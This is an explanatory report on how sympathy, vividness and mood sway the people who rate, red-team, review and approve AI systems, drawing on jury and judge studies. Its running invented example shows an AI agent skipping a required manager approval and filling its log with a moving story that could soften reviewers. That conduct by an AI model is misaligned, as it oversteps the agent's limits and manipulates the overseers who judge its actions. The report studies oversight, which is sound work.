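# How emotion and storytelling sway the people who review AI systems

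## Where people judge AI output, and how feeling can change a verdict

AI developers depend on people to judge what their systems produce. Some people compare pairs of answers so that a model can learn from the comparison. Others try to provoke a model into behaving badly, read records of what it did, or decide whether to release a new version to the public. In this report, a reviewer is anyone whose judgement helps to train, test, approve or restrict an AI system. A reviewer normally works to a criterion, which is the property they are asked to judge, such as accuracy, harmfulness or compliance with a rule.

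Feelings can change such judgements even when nothing relevant to the criterion has changed. Psychologists have studied this for decades in jurors, consumers and charity donors, but seldom in professional AI reviewers, so much of what we can say about AI review is inferred from other settings.

In an invented case, an electricity supplier uses a model as an agent on its accounts desk. The agent must get a duty manager's approval before it cancels a disconnection. At two in the morning a customer writes in, and the agent cancels her disconnection without asking the manager on call. In the log, it writes four paragraphs about a widow of eighty-one alone in her kitchen, the radio her husband used to listen to and her fear of the dark. It concludes that no decent helper could have made her wait.

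A reviewer has to say whether the agent complied with the rule and, if not, how serious the breach was. Suppose a second reviewer gets the same record with one flat line in place of the story: the customer is 81, widowed, alone and afraid of the dark. These are matched versions, which differ in emotional presentation but agree in every fact that bears on the criterion. If reviewers as a group judge the agent more leniently after reading the story than after reading the flat line, the difference is the emotional shift. With a rule this plain, the story probably won't persuade many people that the agent complied, so the shift is more likely to appear in the rating of seriousness.

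In a case like this, what counts as evidence depends on the criterion. If the supplier had asked whether the rule itself is too strict, a reviewer would be right to weigh the widow's age and isolation.

### Four review jobs

In preference rating, the reviewer sees a prompt and two answers, usually with written guidelines, and chooses the better answer. One wrong choice does little harm. A bias shared by many raters, such as favouring the warmer of two equally accurate answers, is more harmful because developers train models on these choices and the model learns the bias.

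The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect many of the raters' choices and use them to fit a second model, called the reward model, which scores an answer by how well raters would probably like it. They treat each choice as a noisy sign of which answer has the higher score. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of these new answers. If the raters had a bias toward consoling phrases, that bias continues to shape the model long after their work ends.

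A red-teamer writes prompts to try to make a live model behave harmfully, so that developers can find and record the fault. The red-teamer also decides whether an answer counts as a failure, how bad it is, and when to give up on a line of attack. If the red-teamer misses a fault, the model may be released to the public with it, and exaggerating a fault can lead developers to train the model to refuse harmless requests.

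In transcript review, the reviewer reads a record of something that has already happened, like the log in the widow's case. The record may run to hundreds of steps, including commands, error messages, files the agent opened, and the agent's own remarks on what it was doing. The reviewer decides whether the agent broke a rule, how serious the breach was, and whether anyone else needs to know. A reviewer who is too lenient closes an incident that should have stayed open, and nobody looks for the cause. The agent's remarks are often the most readable part of the record, so a tired reviewer may rely mostly on the agent's own account of what happened.

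People give approval before an AI system acts or is released. An agent asks permission to send a payment or delete a folder, and a person says yes or no, often after reading only a few lines. On a larger scale, a committee reads a summary of test results and decides whether to release a model. An action approved by mistake can be impossible to undo a second later, and a model released by mistake reaches every user. Mistaken refusals also do harm, mostly by causing delay and preventing useful work.

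### What kind of feeling

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "integral emotion", which arises from the judgement at hand, from "incidental emotion", which carries over from something else. A reviewer's alarm at a transcript in which an agent deletes a customer's backups is integral, while irritation left over from a bad commute is incidental and should not affect the verdict.

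It is harder to decide whether a review should admit integral feeling. Lerner and colleagues treat it as both a guide and a source of error. Anger can move a person to act against injustice, while fear of flying can lead a traveller to drive instead, which carries a higher risk of death per mile. The widow's story also produces integral feeling, since the log itself moves the reviewer. Which integral feelings a review should admit depends on the criterion, and institutions do not always treat feelings evenly. Bandes (2016), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in the Law?*, points out that American judges may tell jurors in death penalty cases to put sympathy aside, while the standard instructions do not mention anger or disgust. Review guidelines could easily repeat this imbalance by warning reviewers about models that plead but not about models that annoy them.

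Sympathy, empathy and distress are easily confused, but they can affect a reviewer differently. Malbois (2022), in *What is Sympathy?*, describes sympathy as feeling for someone and empathy as feeling with them. A reviewer who is sorry for the widow sympathises, while one who feels some of her fright, and knows that the fright is hers, empathises. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, includes this awareness of whose feeling it is in the definition of empathy. When that awareness blurs and the other person's suffering becomes the onlooker's own burden, the result is what Singer calls empathic distress, which often makes people want to withdraw. According to the definitions in *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, distress need not resemble what the other person feels, and it turns a person's concern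 towards themselves. So sympathy might keep a reviewer reading in search of an excuse for the agent, while distress might make the same reviewer close the file early.

Reviewers can have these feelings towards the model as well as the customer. Singer's definition of empathy covers emotions that a person only imagines in someone else. If that definition is extended to machines, a reviewer can empathise with a model that writes about being afraid, whether or not the model feels anything.

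Researchers also disagree about which feelings count as sympathy. Malbois reports that the psychologist Daniel Batson limits the term to feelings towards someone in need, Nancy Eisenberg narrows it further to sorrow or concern, and the philosopher Heidi Maibom includes being happy for someone. Two questionnaires designed to measure a reviewer's sympathy may therefore measure different things.

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. As Blondé and Girandola (2016) give it in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete, rich in images, and close to the reader in time, place or the senses. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, takes up the objection that emotional interest is an effect of a message rather than a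 property of it, so a definition that includes it can't help test whether vivid writing stirs emotion. The study instead defines vividness by how specific a message is about people, their actions, the setting and the outcome. By this standard, "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents" is vivid and "an increase in the probability of an accident" is not.

The narrower definition creates a problem for AI review, because specific details are often evidence. An editor who removes details from a transcript to make it calmer may also remove some of the facts.

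### Five routes from feeling to verdict

Feeling changes a verdict most directly when a reviewer uses the feeling as the answer. Slovic (2000), in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, calls this the affect heuristic. He argues that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative tags, which people consult instead of weighing pros and cons. The shortcut is quick and often sensible. It saves the most effort when the question is complex or mental resources are low, as in much rating work. For example, a rater who can't tell which of two answers about tax law is more accurate might pick the one that felt kinder.

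Emotion can also change a verdict indirectly, by affecting what people notice in the evidence, what they remember and how they interpret it. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from emotion's direct influence on the verdict. A reviewer who pities the widow reads the agent's failure to contact the manager as haste, while a colleague who doesn't pity her reads it as evasion. In some of the theories the paper reviews, the influence runs both ways, so a kinder reading of the facts strengthens the feeling behind it. The particular emotion matters too, since anger and disgust may incline people to look for someone to blame, while sadness and sympathy may incline them to look for someone to help.

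Reviewers have trouble noticing this indirect influence in themselves, because they have examined the evidence and can give reasons for their verdict. They may sincerely deny that they relied on feeling.

Stories can also sway reviewers by absorbing them. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) uses its title phrase for an experience in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the events of a narrative. Their theory holds that fewer objections come to mind for a reader in this state. A reviewer absorbed in the widow's night may not ask why the agent didn't ring the manager. Green and Appel list the ingredients of a narrative as characters, events in time, and links of cause and effect between them, and an agent's transcript can supply all of these even if the model has written nothing moving. Absorbed readers may still argue with a character while accepting the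 story as a whole, so a reviewer who sees the agent as a character behaving badly may keep some objections.

Liking the speaker can also sway a verdict, and that liking need not depend on anything in the case. Phalen and colleagues quote a juror from the trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who said that "it's tough to convict somebody, especially somebody so likable", although the jury did convict her on four counts. People may extend the same favour to software. Green and Appel describe the "computers are social actors" view, which holds that people automatically respond to computers and AI systems as they would to real social partners. For example, a red-teamer who has enjoyed a model's jokes all afternoon might mark a borderline answer as harmless.

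Finally, earlier items in the queue can affect a reviewer's mood. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) explains that people ask themselves how they feel about the thing in front of them and mistake the mood they are already in for a reaction to it. A reviewer who has spent the morning reading accounts of child abuse might therefore mark a clumsy but harmless joke as offensive. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that mild moods can cause more trouble in this way than strong emotions, because a person in a rage usually knows the cause and can allow for it. Once the rage has faded into vague bad temper, the person no longer thinks of the cause but still feels some of the anger.

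Several of these influences can affect one verdict, but they should produce different patterns. If reviewers who read the widow's story agree with everyone else about what happened and differ only on how serious it was, they are probably judging directly by feeling. If they also give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the agent knew that a manager was on call, the feeling has changed how they interpret the evidence. If a mood from earlier work is affecting verdicts, they should vary with the order of the items.

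### Automation bias is a different problem

Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting a machine's advice too much. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated systems, in which people favour the system's recommendation over their own judgement even when more accurate information contradicts it. This can lead to errors of commission, where people act on a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows about it and follows the machine anyway.

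Automation bias doesn't require any emotion. Suppose the electricity supplier has a second model that screens transcripts, and it labels the widow's case "compliant". A reviewer who accepts the label without opening the log shows automation bias, and a plain green tick would have had the same effect. A reviewer who opens the log, reads the story and judges the agent more leniently because of it shows an emotional shift.

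Deference to a machine and the emotional effect of its prose can occur together. If the agent writes movingly that it acted within the rules, a reviewer who agrees may be deferring to the machine, responding to the prose, or both. Restating the same claim in a flat tone helps to separate the two, since only the deference should remain. Overload worsens both. Romeo and Conti name it among the main causes of automation bias, and Slovic expects people with few mental resources to spare to find the affect heuristic especially useful.

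Psychologists often report the size of a shift as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). When Blondé and Girandola compare vivid with plain messages, for example, a d of 0.5 would mean the two averages were half a standard deviation apart. For two quantities that both vary by degree, such as how absorbed readers were and how lenient their verdicts were, psychologists usually report r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. A correlation alone cannot show whether one quantity caused the other.

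## Deciding which emotional reactions should count

Whether a feeling is relevant depends on the criterion, so whoever writes the criterion has to decide which reactions count before anyone tries to measure or reduce the emotional shift. In the widow's case, pity is irrelevant to whether the agent got approval, but it might help a reviewer estimate how much harm a disconnection would have done. American courts face a similar problem with juries, and their test adapts fairly well to AI review.

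### Rule 403 as a model

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as given on Indiana University's *Rule 403* page, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value, meaning how far it helps to prove a point in dispute. The drafters' notes on the same page define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis" and add that this basis is commonly, though not necessarily, emotional.

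Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it damages one side. The textbook chapter *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that a rule against all damaging evidence would exclude confessions, which damage defendants more than almost anything else could. Its classic example of unfair prejudice is a gruesome photograph in a murder trial, which may upset jurors so much that they stop evaluating it rationally.

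The Supreme Court explained how to do the weighing in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), available on FindLaw. Prosecutors had charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. The earlier felony was also an assault, and he feared that jurors who knew this would convict him for being a violent man. He offered to admit to a qualifying conviction so that nobody would need to name the crime. The prosecutors refused and the trial judge sided with them, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge was wrong. The majority said that judges should compare a piece of evidence with any available substitute, and discount the original evidence if the substitute proves the same point with less risk.

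But the majority did not want trials reduced to bare admissions. "A syllogism is not a story," Justice Souter wrote, and jurors who notice a gap in the account may wonder what the lawyers are hiding. Prosecutors can therefore usually present the full story of what a defendant did, even if the defendant offers to admit it. Old Chief's admission was an adequate substitute because his earlier conviction was not part of that story. Similarly, a reviewer needs to know what the electricity supplier's agent did and in what order, but can judge compliance without hearing about the husband's radio.

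Reviewers of AI systems can apply the comparison with a substitute by asking whether the verdict should change if the emotional presentation changed but the facts relevant to the criterion did not. If it shouldn't, any difference between verdicts on matched versions is an error. If it seems that it should, the presentation is one of the things under review, and the criterion should mention it. Much of the question's value is that reviewers must list the relevant facts before they can answer it. It doesn't reveal which of two differing verdicts is right, though. Reviewers may misjudge the flat version because it was too dull for them to notice how frail the customer was.

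A judge can keep a photograph from the jury, but a person reviewing an AI system usually sees the whole transcript and can't forget it. The people who write the guidelines should therefore decide in advance which emotional reactions count.

They should also avoid treating emotion itself as the danger, a mistake that *Tell Us a Story but Don't Make it a Good One* (Koehlert-Page, 2015) finds in many Rule 403 opinions. Judges often describe emotion this way when they exclude evidence, yet courts readily admit upsetting evidence when one side has to prove a person's emotional state.

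### Four hard cases

Suppose a red-teamer gets a model to describe a killing in revolting detail, and the criterion is whether the answer would help someone plan violence. A dry paragraph containing the same practical information should get the same verdict, so the reviewer's disgust shouldn't count. It would be more dangerous for the reviewer to give a tidy list of instructions a low severity score because it isn't disgusting. If the policy prohibits gratuitous gore, the revolting detail is relevant, and disgust is a good reason to look closely. But it is only one person's reaction, and other users may have very different limits.

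Whether a reply's warmth should count depends on what is being rated. If a user asks how to close their late father's bank account, and two replies give identical steps but one begins with condolences, the condolences shouldn't affect a rating of accuracy, though they may well affect a rating of tone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the company's published rules for model behaviour, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", so a rater applying that version would have to consider warmth. Scoring accuracy and tone separately keeps the condolences from raising both. Even for tone, the rater's own feelings are an imperfect guide, since some grieving people just want the steps.

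A sad story attached to a forbidden request is harder to judge, because stories contain facts as well as feeling. Suppose a model's rules forbid helping anyone get into another person's email account, except for the executor of a dead person's estate. A user writes that the account belonged to her sister, who died in March, and that it holds the last photographs of her. Her grief doesn't change what the rule forbids. If she also says that she is her sister's executor, that claim affects the verdict, so a matched version has to keep it. The mention of the photographs shouldn't make the claim more believable to a reviewer. A reviewer who thinks grieving relatives deserve an exception should report a gap in the rules instead of marking the answer compliant.

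The last case is a model that expresses distress. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers reliably drew such expressions from Google's Gemma and Gemini models, which showed high distress when users repeatedly rejected their answers. No other model they tested did this reliably. These expressions may be important evidence for a safety reviewer, because the paper warns that a model might abandon tasks, refuse requests or pursue other goals to reduce its distress. A calmer version of the transcript should therefore still record that the model asked to stop, and how often. Once that is recorded, neither pity for the model nor irritation with it should affect the safety verdict.

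If the criterion is the model's possible welfare, the changed-presentation question has no agreed answer, because people disagree about whether a model's plea is evidence of suffering or just a style of writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that AI systems should evoke emotional responses that fit their capacities and moral standing. According to the paper, designers can follow this policy only if they can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence.

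A reviewer's pity doesn't establish that a model is suffering, partly because training affects how much distress a model expresses. *Gemma Needs Help* compared three model families and found that they expressed negative emotion at similar rates before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which suggests that this later training produced much of the difference between the finished models. A calm transcript doesn't establish that a model is free of distress either, since, according to the paper, developers who remove the expressions may leave their causes in place. A welfare reviewer can at best record what the model wrote, and under what conditions, without claiming to know what it felt.

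### The case for emotion as information

Some legal scholars would give feeling a larger role than these answers do. Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie reported experiments in which judges deciding the same legal question tended to favour the more sympathetic litigant. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney (2015) accepts the results but denies that they show much about emotion in general.

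Maroney first distinguishes affect from emotion. Affect is the quick sense of good or bad that people consult when they use the affect heuristic. Emotions include affect but usually also involve a more complex judgement, which the person can often put into words. The experiments used short scenarios about likeable and unlikeable people, so in Maroney's view they tested only affect.

The next premise is that the judgement within an emotion may or may not be accurate and fair. A reviewer who is angry with an agent for hiding an error believes that it hid one, and a colleague can check the log to see whether it did. If it did, the anger has drawn attention to a relevant fact.

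Maroney adds that people can examine their emotions and "feel slow" as well as think slowly. For example, a judge might have to sentence a drug addict for fraud. The defendant sincerely wants to recover, and his children will otherwise go into foster care, but an elderly woman who lost her home to the fraud has just described what it did to her. The judge will probably feel several conflicting emotions, each with reasons behind it, and liking or disliking the defendant won't resolve them.

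Some standards also require a judge to understand what is at stake for other people. *In Defense of Judicial Empathy* (Colby, 2012) argues that American law often requires judges to decide what is reasonable or to balance competing interests, which they can't do well unless they see the case from every side. When the Supreme Court considered a school's strip search of a student, for example, the majority took into account how frightening and humiliating it was for her. Severity ratings in AI review are similar, because a reviewer who can't imagine being 81 and without electricity will probably underrate how serious a wrongful disconnection is.

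Neither Colby nor Bandes (2015) thinks that judges should rule for whoever they feel sorry for. In *Empathy and Article III*, Bandes treats empathy as a capacity for understanding, which a judge can use towards both parties. Unlike sympathy, it need not bring a desire to relieve anyone's suffering.

The final premise is that judges who try to exclude empathy will exercise it anyway. Bandes argues that people empathise most easily with those who resemble them, and that this takes so little effort that they mistake it for neutrality. Colby's example is Justice Scalia, who thought it common sense that police could stop young men who ran at the sight of them. The legal scholar Tracey Maclin replied that a Black youth might have reasons to run unrelated to guilt. Lee (2013) goes further in *Empathy as the Litmus Test for Impartiality* and argues that objective judging requires empathy.

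These arguments rest mainly on legal cases and psychological theory, not on measurements of whether empathetic judges decide more accurately. They give good reason to think that feeling can help a reviewer notice facts, but weaker reason to think it helps the reviewer decide how much those facts matter.

### The case against

Sympathy can lead to unequal treatment even if every decision is lawful. Suppose review guidelines allow a severity score of 2 or 3 for a certain breach. A reviewer gives 2 when the agent broke the rule for the widow and 3 when it did the same for a rude landlord facing the same loss. Both scores are allowed, but the reviewer has treated like cases differently for a reason the guidelines don't recognise. The legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, whom Colby cites, argues that judges should not use sympathy even to break a tie between two equally strong legal arguments.

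Critics also object that emotion leads people to favour whoever is in view. Bandes quotes one such critic, John Hasnas, who argues that rules help judges resist aiding people they can see at the expense of people they can't. Colby describes two 1995 experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues that support this worry. In one, participants assigned either a pleasant or an unpleasant task to a woman who had written that her boyfriend had left her. Participants told to stay detached gave her the pleasant task half the time, while those told to imagine her feelings did so 75% of the time. The second group still overwhelmingly believed that a coin toss was the fairest way to assign the tasks.

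In the other experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a fictitious ten-year-old with a fatal disease, and could move her to the top of a waiting list for help. They knew that children with greater need or less time to live would then wait longer. Those who had imagined Sheri's feelings were far more likely to move her up. An AI reviewer with one moving transcript is in a similar position, because the transcript doesn't show the other people a lenient verdict might affect.

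Empathy can make people harsher as well as more lenient. Cormack (2021), in *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate*, warns that a judge who empathises with a victim may sentence the defendant more severely. Similarly, a reviewer who feels for a customer harmed by an agent might exaggerate the agent's fault.

Both sides make substantial concessions. Maroney agrees that quick likes and dislikes may push judges towards one defensible ruling over another, and that judges should examine them. Bandes (2017), in *Compassion and the rule of law*, accepts that compassion is not a reliable guide to who should win. Colby takes the Batson experiments seriously, but points out that nobody asked the participants to empathise with the other people affected. On the other side, Cormack thinks empathy can help a judge understand a defendant's motives and weigh the harm a punishment would do. Even Scalia,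 as Maroney notes, accepted that the evidence may properly lead a judge to think badly of a defendant.

For a review team, critics and defenders of emotional reactions disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a reviewer may reread the record because of a feeling, as long as the facts found there can support the verdict on their own. When the criterion is a plain rule, reviewers usually find little more by rereading, and the critics have the stronger case. The defenders' case is stronger when reviewers have to judge severity, provided that they also think about people who don't appear in the transcript.

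### Writing the answer into the instructions

A typical bad instruction would be:

> Be objective, and do not let your emotions affect your rating.

Telling reviewers to ignore their emotions doesn't tell them which facts matter. A conscientious reviewer might ignore a widow's age even when estimating harm, or mark down a kind reply for being kind. Reviewers who don't realise that a feeling has influenced them will think they have already complied.

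Since 2016, victims in Dutch criminal courts have been free to speak about any aspect of the case in their statements, but judges may not use the statements as evidence. Bosma (2024), in *Being in two minds*, analysed observers' notes from 23 hearings and found that judges made room for empathy with victims, although combining this with objectivity left them uncertain. The study didn't test whether the statements changed any verdicts. Still, a review form can similarly include a place for reviewers to record their reactions, separate from their verdict.

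An improved instruction for the electricity supplier might read:

> 1. Did the agent have the duty manager's approval before it cancelled the disconnection? Answer yes or no, regardless of the customer's circumstances or how the agent described them.
> 2. How serious was any breach? Consider what harm skipping the approval could have caused, to this customer or anyone else, and whether the supplier could have undone it. Count the customer's circumstances only where they change that harm.
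> 3. If anything in the record moved, alarmed or annoyed you, name the fact that caused the reaction and say whether it bears on question 1 or 2. If it bears on neither, answer both without it.
> 4. If you think the approval rule is wrong, explain why here without changing your other answers.

The third item covers annoyance as well as pity, which avoids the imbalance in American death penalty instructions. The fourth gives reviewers a place to object to the rule, so they don't have to object by lowering the severity score.

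## What juries and judges show about sympathy, anger and disgust

Of the people whose verdicts researchers have studied, judges are probably the most similar to trained reviewers of AI systems. They apply written rules to a written record, they do it for a living, and their oath requires them to put aside their feelings about the parties. Most think they succeed. Elena Kagan told senators at her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing that judging is "law all the way down".

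### Judges and likeable litigants

In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested that belief on about 1,800 judges, nearly all American and the rest Canadian. They spoke at 18 judicial training sessions between 2008 and 2013, and before each talk they asked the audience to decide a few one-page hypothetical cases. The talks had vague titles, the answers were anonymous, and nearly everyone took part. Each case had at least two versions, which raised the same legal question but usually differed in how sympathetic the litigant was. Each judge read one randomly assigned version of a case.

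In one case, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some read that he was a father trying to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down someone who had stolen from it. Of those who answered, 44% ruled against the father and 60% against the hired killer, although the man's reason for entering the country has no bearing on whether he forged a document. The 16-point gap means that at least roughly one judge in six would have ruled differently on the other version, but most judges might still have ruled the same way on both.

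The federal judges in this experiment also chose a sentence, where they could properly consider the man's motive, and they did. Among those who found forgery, the average sentence was 5.2 months for the father and 7.9 for the killer. But sympathy seems to have affected the legal ruling too. Of the federal judges whose sentences the paper reports, 19 out of 39 (49%) found that the father had committed forgery, compared with 36 out of 57 (63%) for the killer. That is too few judges to prove anything alone, and the ruling also set the recommended range for the sentence, so the two decisions weren't fully separate. Still, it suggests that pity may affect how reviewers answer a question about compliance, even when the form asks about severity separately.

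The gap was wider in a case about medical marijuana. An invented law protected patients if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would probably help them, and the defendant had obtained his doctor's statement only after his arrest. Judges dismissed the charge 84% of the time when the defendant was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, and 54% of the time when he was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures who was on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend.

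Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two men almost identically, dismissing the charge 76% and 74% of the time. Their specialist knowledge may not explain this, because the New York judges in the experiment also sat in a criminal court and had the widest gap of all, at 81% and 38%. Only 36 of the Canadian specialists answered, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

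Sympathy swayed even bankruptcy judges, who decide whether to cancel debts all the time. Wistrich and colleagues gave 201 of them, more than half of those then sitting, the case of a debtor who had put $3,276 on a new credit card during a trip to Florida. Of the judges told that the trip was a spring-break holiday, 32% cancelled the debt, compared with 52% of those told that the debtor was visiting a mother with cancer and had spent some of the money on her medicine. Wistrich and colleagues concede that the two versions are imperfectly matched. The bank claimed that the debtor had never expected to repay, and a judge might reasonably think that less likely of a devoted son or daughter.

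The strip-search experiment is especially useful for reviewers because it included a possible remedy. In it, 231 Minnesota judges decided whether a city could strip-search everyone who entered the general population of its jail. The plaintiff challenged the whole policy, so the judges were in effect deciding for every future prisoner, and it shouldn't have mattered who was suing. When the plaintiff was a 19-year-old student arrested at a protest over tuition fees, 84% of judges ruled against the city, compared with 50% when the plaintiff was a man who had attacked a shop clerk with a razor blade.

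Other judges read that the same plaintiff was suing on behalf of a class of people. The student now won 65% of the time, while the razor attacker's rate hardly changed, at 51%. Wistrich and colleagues think the class action reminded judges of all the other prisoners, and that the judges imagined those prisoners as more like the attacker than the student. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, but the evidence for a real effect is borderline. If the class action had no effect on the gap, chance alone would produce a change this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. A review form could easily include a similar reminder by asking what the verdict would mean for all the customers an agent deals with.

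Two further experiments relied less on personal sympathy. In the first, a janitor at a ferry terminal had failed a random drug test, and judges had to decide whether his job was risky enough to other people to justify testing him. What the test found was irrelevant to that question, but 44% admitted the evidence when the drug was marijuana and 55% when it was heroin (p = 0.08). One group, New York City's administrative law judges, showed no gap. The other groups read a stronger version, with more heroin and a list of contacts at a local high school, and 42% of them admitted the evidence for marijuana and 56% for heroin (p = 0.04). About a fifth of the judges didn't answer, and some of those who did may have been thinking of the harm a freed heroin dealer could do rather than reacting to the man himself. In the second experiment, judges set punitive damages for a polluter. The median award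 was $1 million if he came from their own state and $1.5 million if he came from a neighbouring one.

One experiment failed to show that sympathy sways judges. Sixty Ohio judges, sitting as an appeal court, had to uphold or reverse a ruling against the strip-search policy. Some read that the plaintiff was an armed robber, and 63% of them upheld the ruling. Others read that the plaintiff was a Catholic nun whom police had arrested at an antiwar protest, and 48% of them upheld it. Sympathy for the nun would predict the opposite, though with only 53 answers the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Wistrich and colleagues, who report the result in a footnote, suspect that the politics of the protest interfered. They also note that the task was unusual for their research because these judges were reviewing someone else's decision. Nobody has established whether checking a colleague's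 verdict weakens the influence of sympathy, a question that matters to any team with a second tier of reviewers.

Experience changed how lenient judges were, but not how much the litigant affected their rulings. In the visa case, newly appointed judges ruled against the father 54% of the time and the killer 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 56% for experienced judges. Experience made no significant difference to the gap in the marijuana or bankruptcy cases either. A review team therefore has little reason to exempt senior reviewers from its safeguards.

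Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges knowingly favoured anyone. They suspect motivated reasoning, and cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. In the marijuana case, judges could easily justify whichever ruling they wanted. They could dismiss the charge by saying that the law set no deadline for the doctor's statement, or refuse to dismiss it by saying that late statements invite abuse.

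If this explanation is right, emotion should shift judgements most where the rule is vague. The electricity supplier's rule was clear, but suppose the duty manager had once told the agent to "use your judgement with vulnerable customers". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that was approval, so one who pities the widow could say it was, and one annoyed by the agent's prose could say it wasn't.

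In the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, legally irrelevant details changed the rulings of experienced judges, usually by 10 to 35 percentage points. The experiments don't show what the judges felt, because the researchers never asked them. Maroney's objection that such sketches test only quick likes and dislikes is also valid.

### Gruesome photographs

Most of the evidence on disgust and anger comes from mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a trial and give a verdict that has no consequences. Researchers have often shown them photographs of injuries. Courts tend to assume that such photographs do little to bias jurors. In 1998 an Australian judge admitted post-mortem photographs partly because people see "blood and guts" on television every week.

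In *Gruesome evidence and emotion* (2006), Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave 102 Australian psychology students a murder case with no photographs, neutral photographs or gruesome ones. Their university reported conviction rates of 8.8% without photographs and 41.2% with gruesome ones in a press release, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007). The university also said that gruesome evidence could make jurors up to five times more likely to convict.

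But neutral photographs produced a conviction rate of 38.2%. With 34 students in each group, the three percentages work out to 3 convictions without photographs, 13 with neutral ones and 14 with gruesome ones. Perhaps any photographs made the prosecution's case seem more concrete or better documented. Without the neutral group, readers would naturally have attributed the whole increase to emotion.

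The same mistake is easy to make in AI review. Suppose reviewers judge an incident more harshly when the file includes screenshots of a customer's furious messages. To test whether the anger causes the harsher judgments, the team should compare that file with one containing unemotional screenshots, because a file with no screenshots differs in more than its emotional tone.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers has a different problem, because the two accounts it compared describe different crimes. Among students who read a gruesome account, 34.4% convicted a man of murdering his estranged wife, compared with 13.9% of those who read a milder one. In the milder account the killer stabbed her in the chest, while in the gruesome one the killer tortured her for half an hour and tried to behead the corpse. A juror might reasonably think that such savagery points to someone with a personal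 grudge.

Later research has made the role of emotion less clear. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reviewed nine experiments that tested whether gruesome evidence influences verdicts through emotion, and four did not find that it does. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had traced part of the effect of gruesome evidence to anger at the defendant, but six of the seven other experiments that measured anger did not find this. One of the six was by Goodman-Delahunty and another colleague, who asked 108 schoolteachers specifically about negative feelings towards the defendant.

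Three experiments found that disgust led to guilty verdicts, and three found no such link. Van Doorn and colleagues side with the positive results, mainly because those experiments had larger samples. They conclude that disgust accounts for most of the effect of emotion on verdicts, and that fear and sadness have little influence. One possible reason, from a theory they discuss, is that anger and disgust tend to come with a feeling of certainty, whereas fear and sadness make people unsure and so more careful. Not all the negative results are informative, however. The largest of the nine experiments, with 532 students, found no significant change in any emotion, but the students hadn't found its pictures especially gruesome.

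Whatever the route, gruesome photographs do seem to affect verdicts, but by much less than fivefold. Rebecca Grady and colleagues combined the available experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis. According to van Doorn and colleagues, it showed slightly more guilty verdicts with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, and a larger difference when the comparison was with no pictures. Phalen, Salerno and colleagues, in *White Mock Jurors’ Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* (*Law and Human Behavior*, 2023), quote an effect size from the same meta-analysis which implies that the photographs accounted for about 3% of the variation in judgements. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.36.

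### How a feeling spreads to other evidence

A reaction to one part of a case can also change how people assess the rest of it. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed this in 1999 with a dispute over a message on a website's bulletin board. As Wistrich and colleagues describe the experiment, participants had to decide whether the message was more like a newspaper article, which could make its writer liable for libel, or a telephone call, which could not. The researchers described one litigant as either likeable or odious, and participants tended to pick whichever comparison let the likeable person win or made the odious one lose.

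The participants then considered an unrelated case that depended on the same question and gave the same answer, even though the likeable or odious person had no part in it. Similarly, a reviewer who decides, out of pity for the widow, that a manager's old remark counts as approval may read the rule that way in the next ten transcripts, even though none of them is moving. An audit that checked only the emotional transcripts would miss most of the resulting errors.

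Sympathies can even affect what people think they saw. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Wistrich and colleagues also describe, everyone watched the same video of police breaking up a protest. Liberal viewers saw a violent demonstration if they believed the protesters opposed abortion and a peaceful one if they believed they supported gay rights. Conservative viewers saw the reverse. Political loyalty differs from pity, but the finding suggests that a reviewer's answers to factual questions may not be a neutral check on the verdict.

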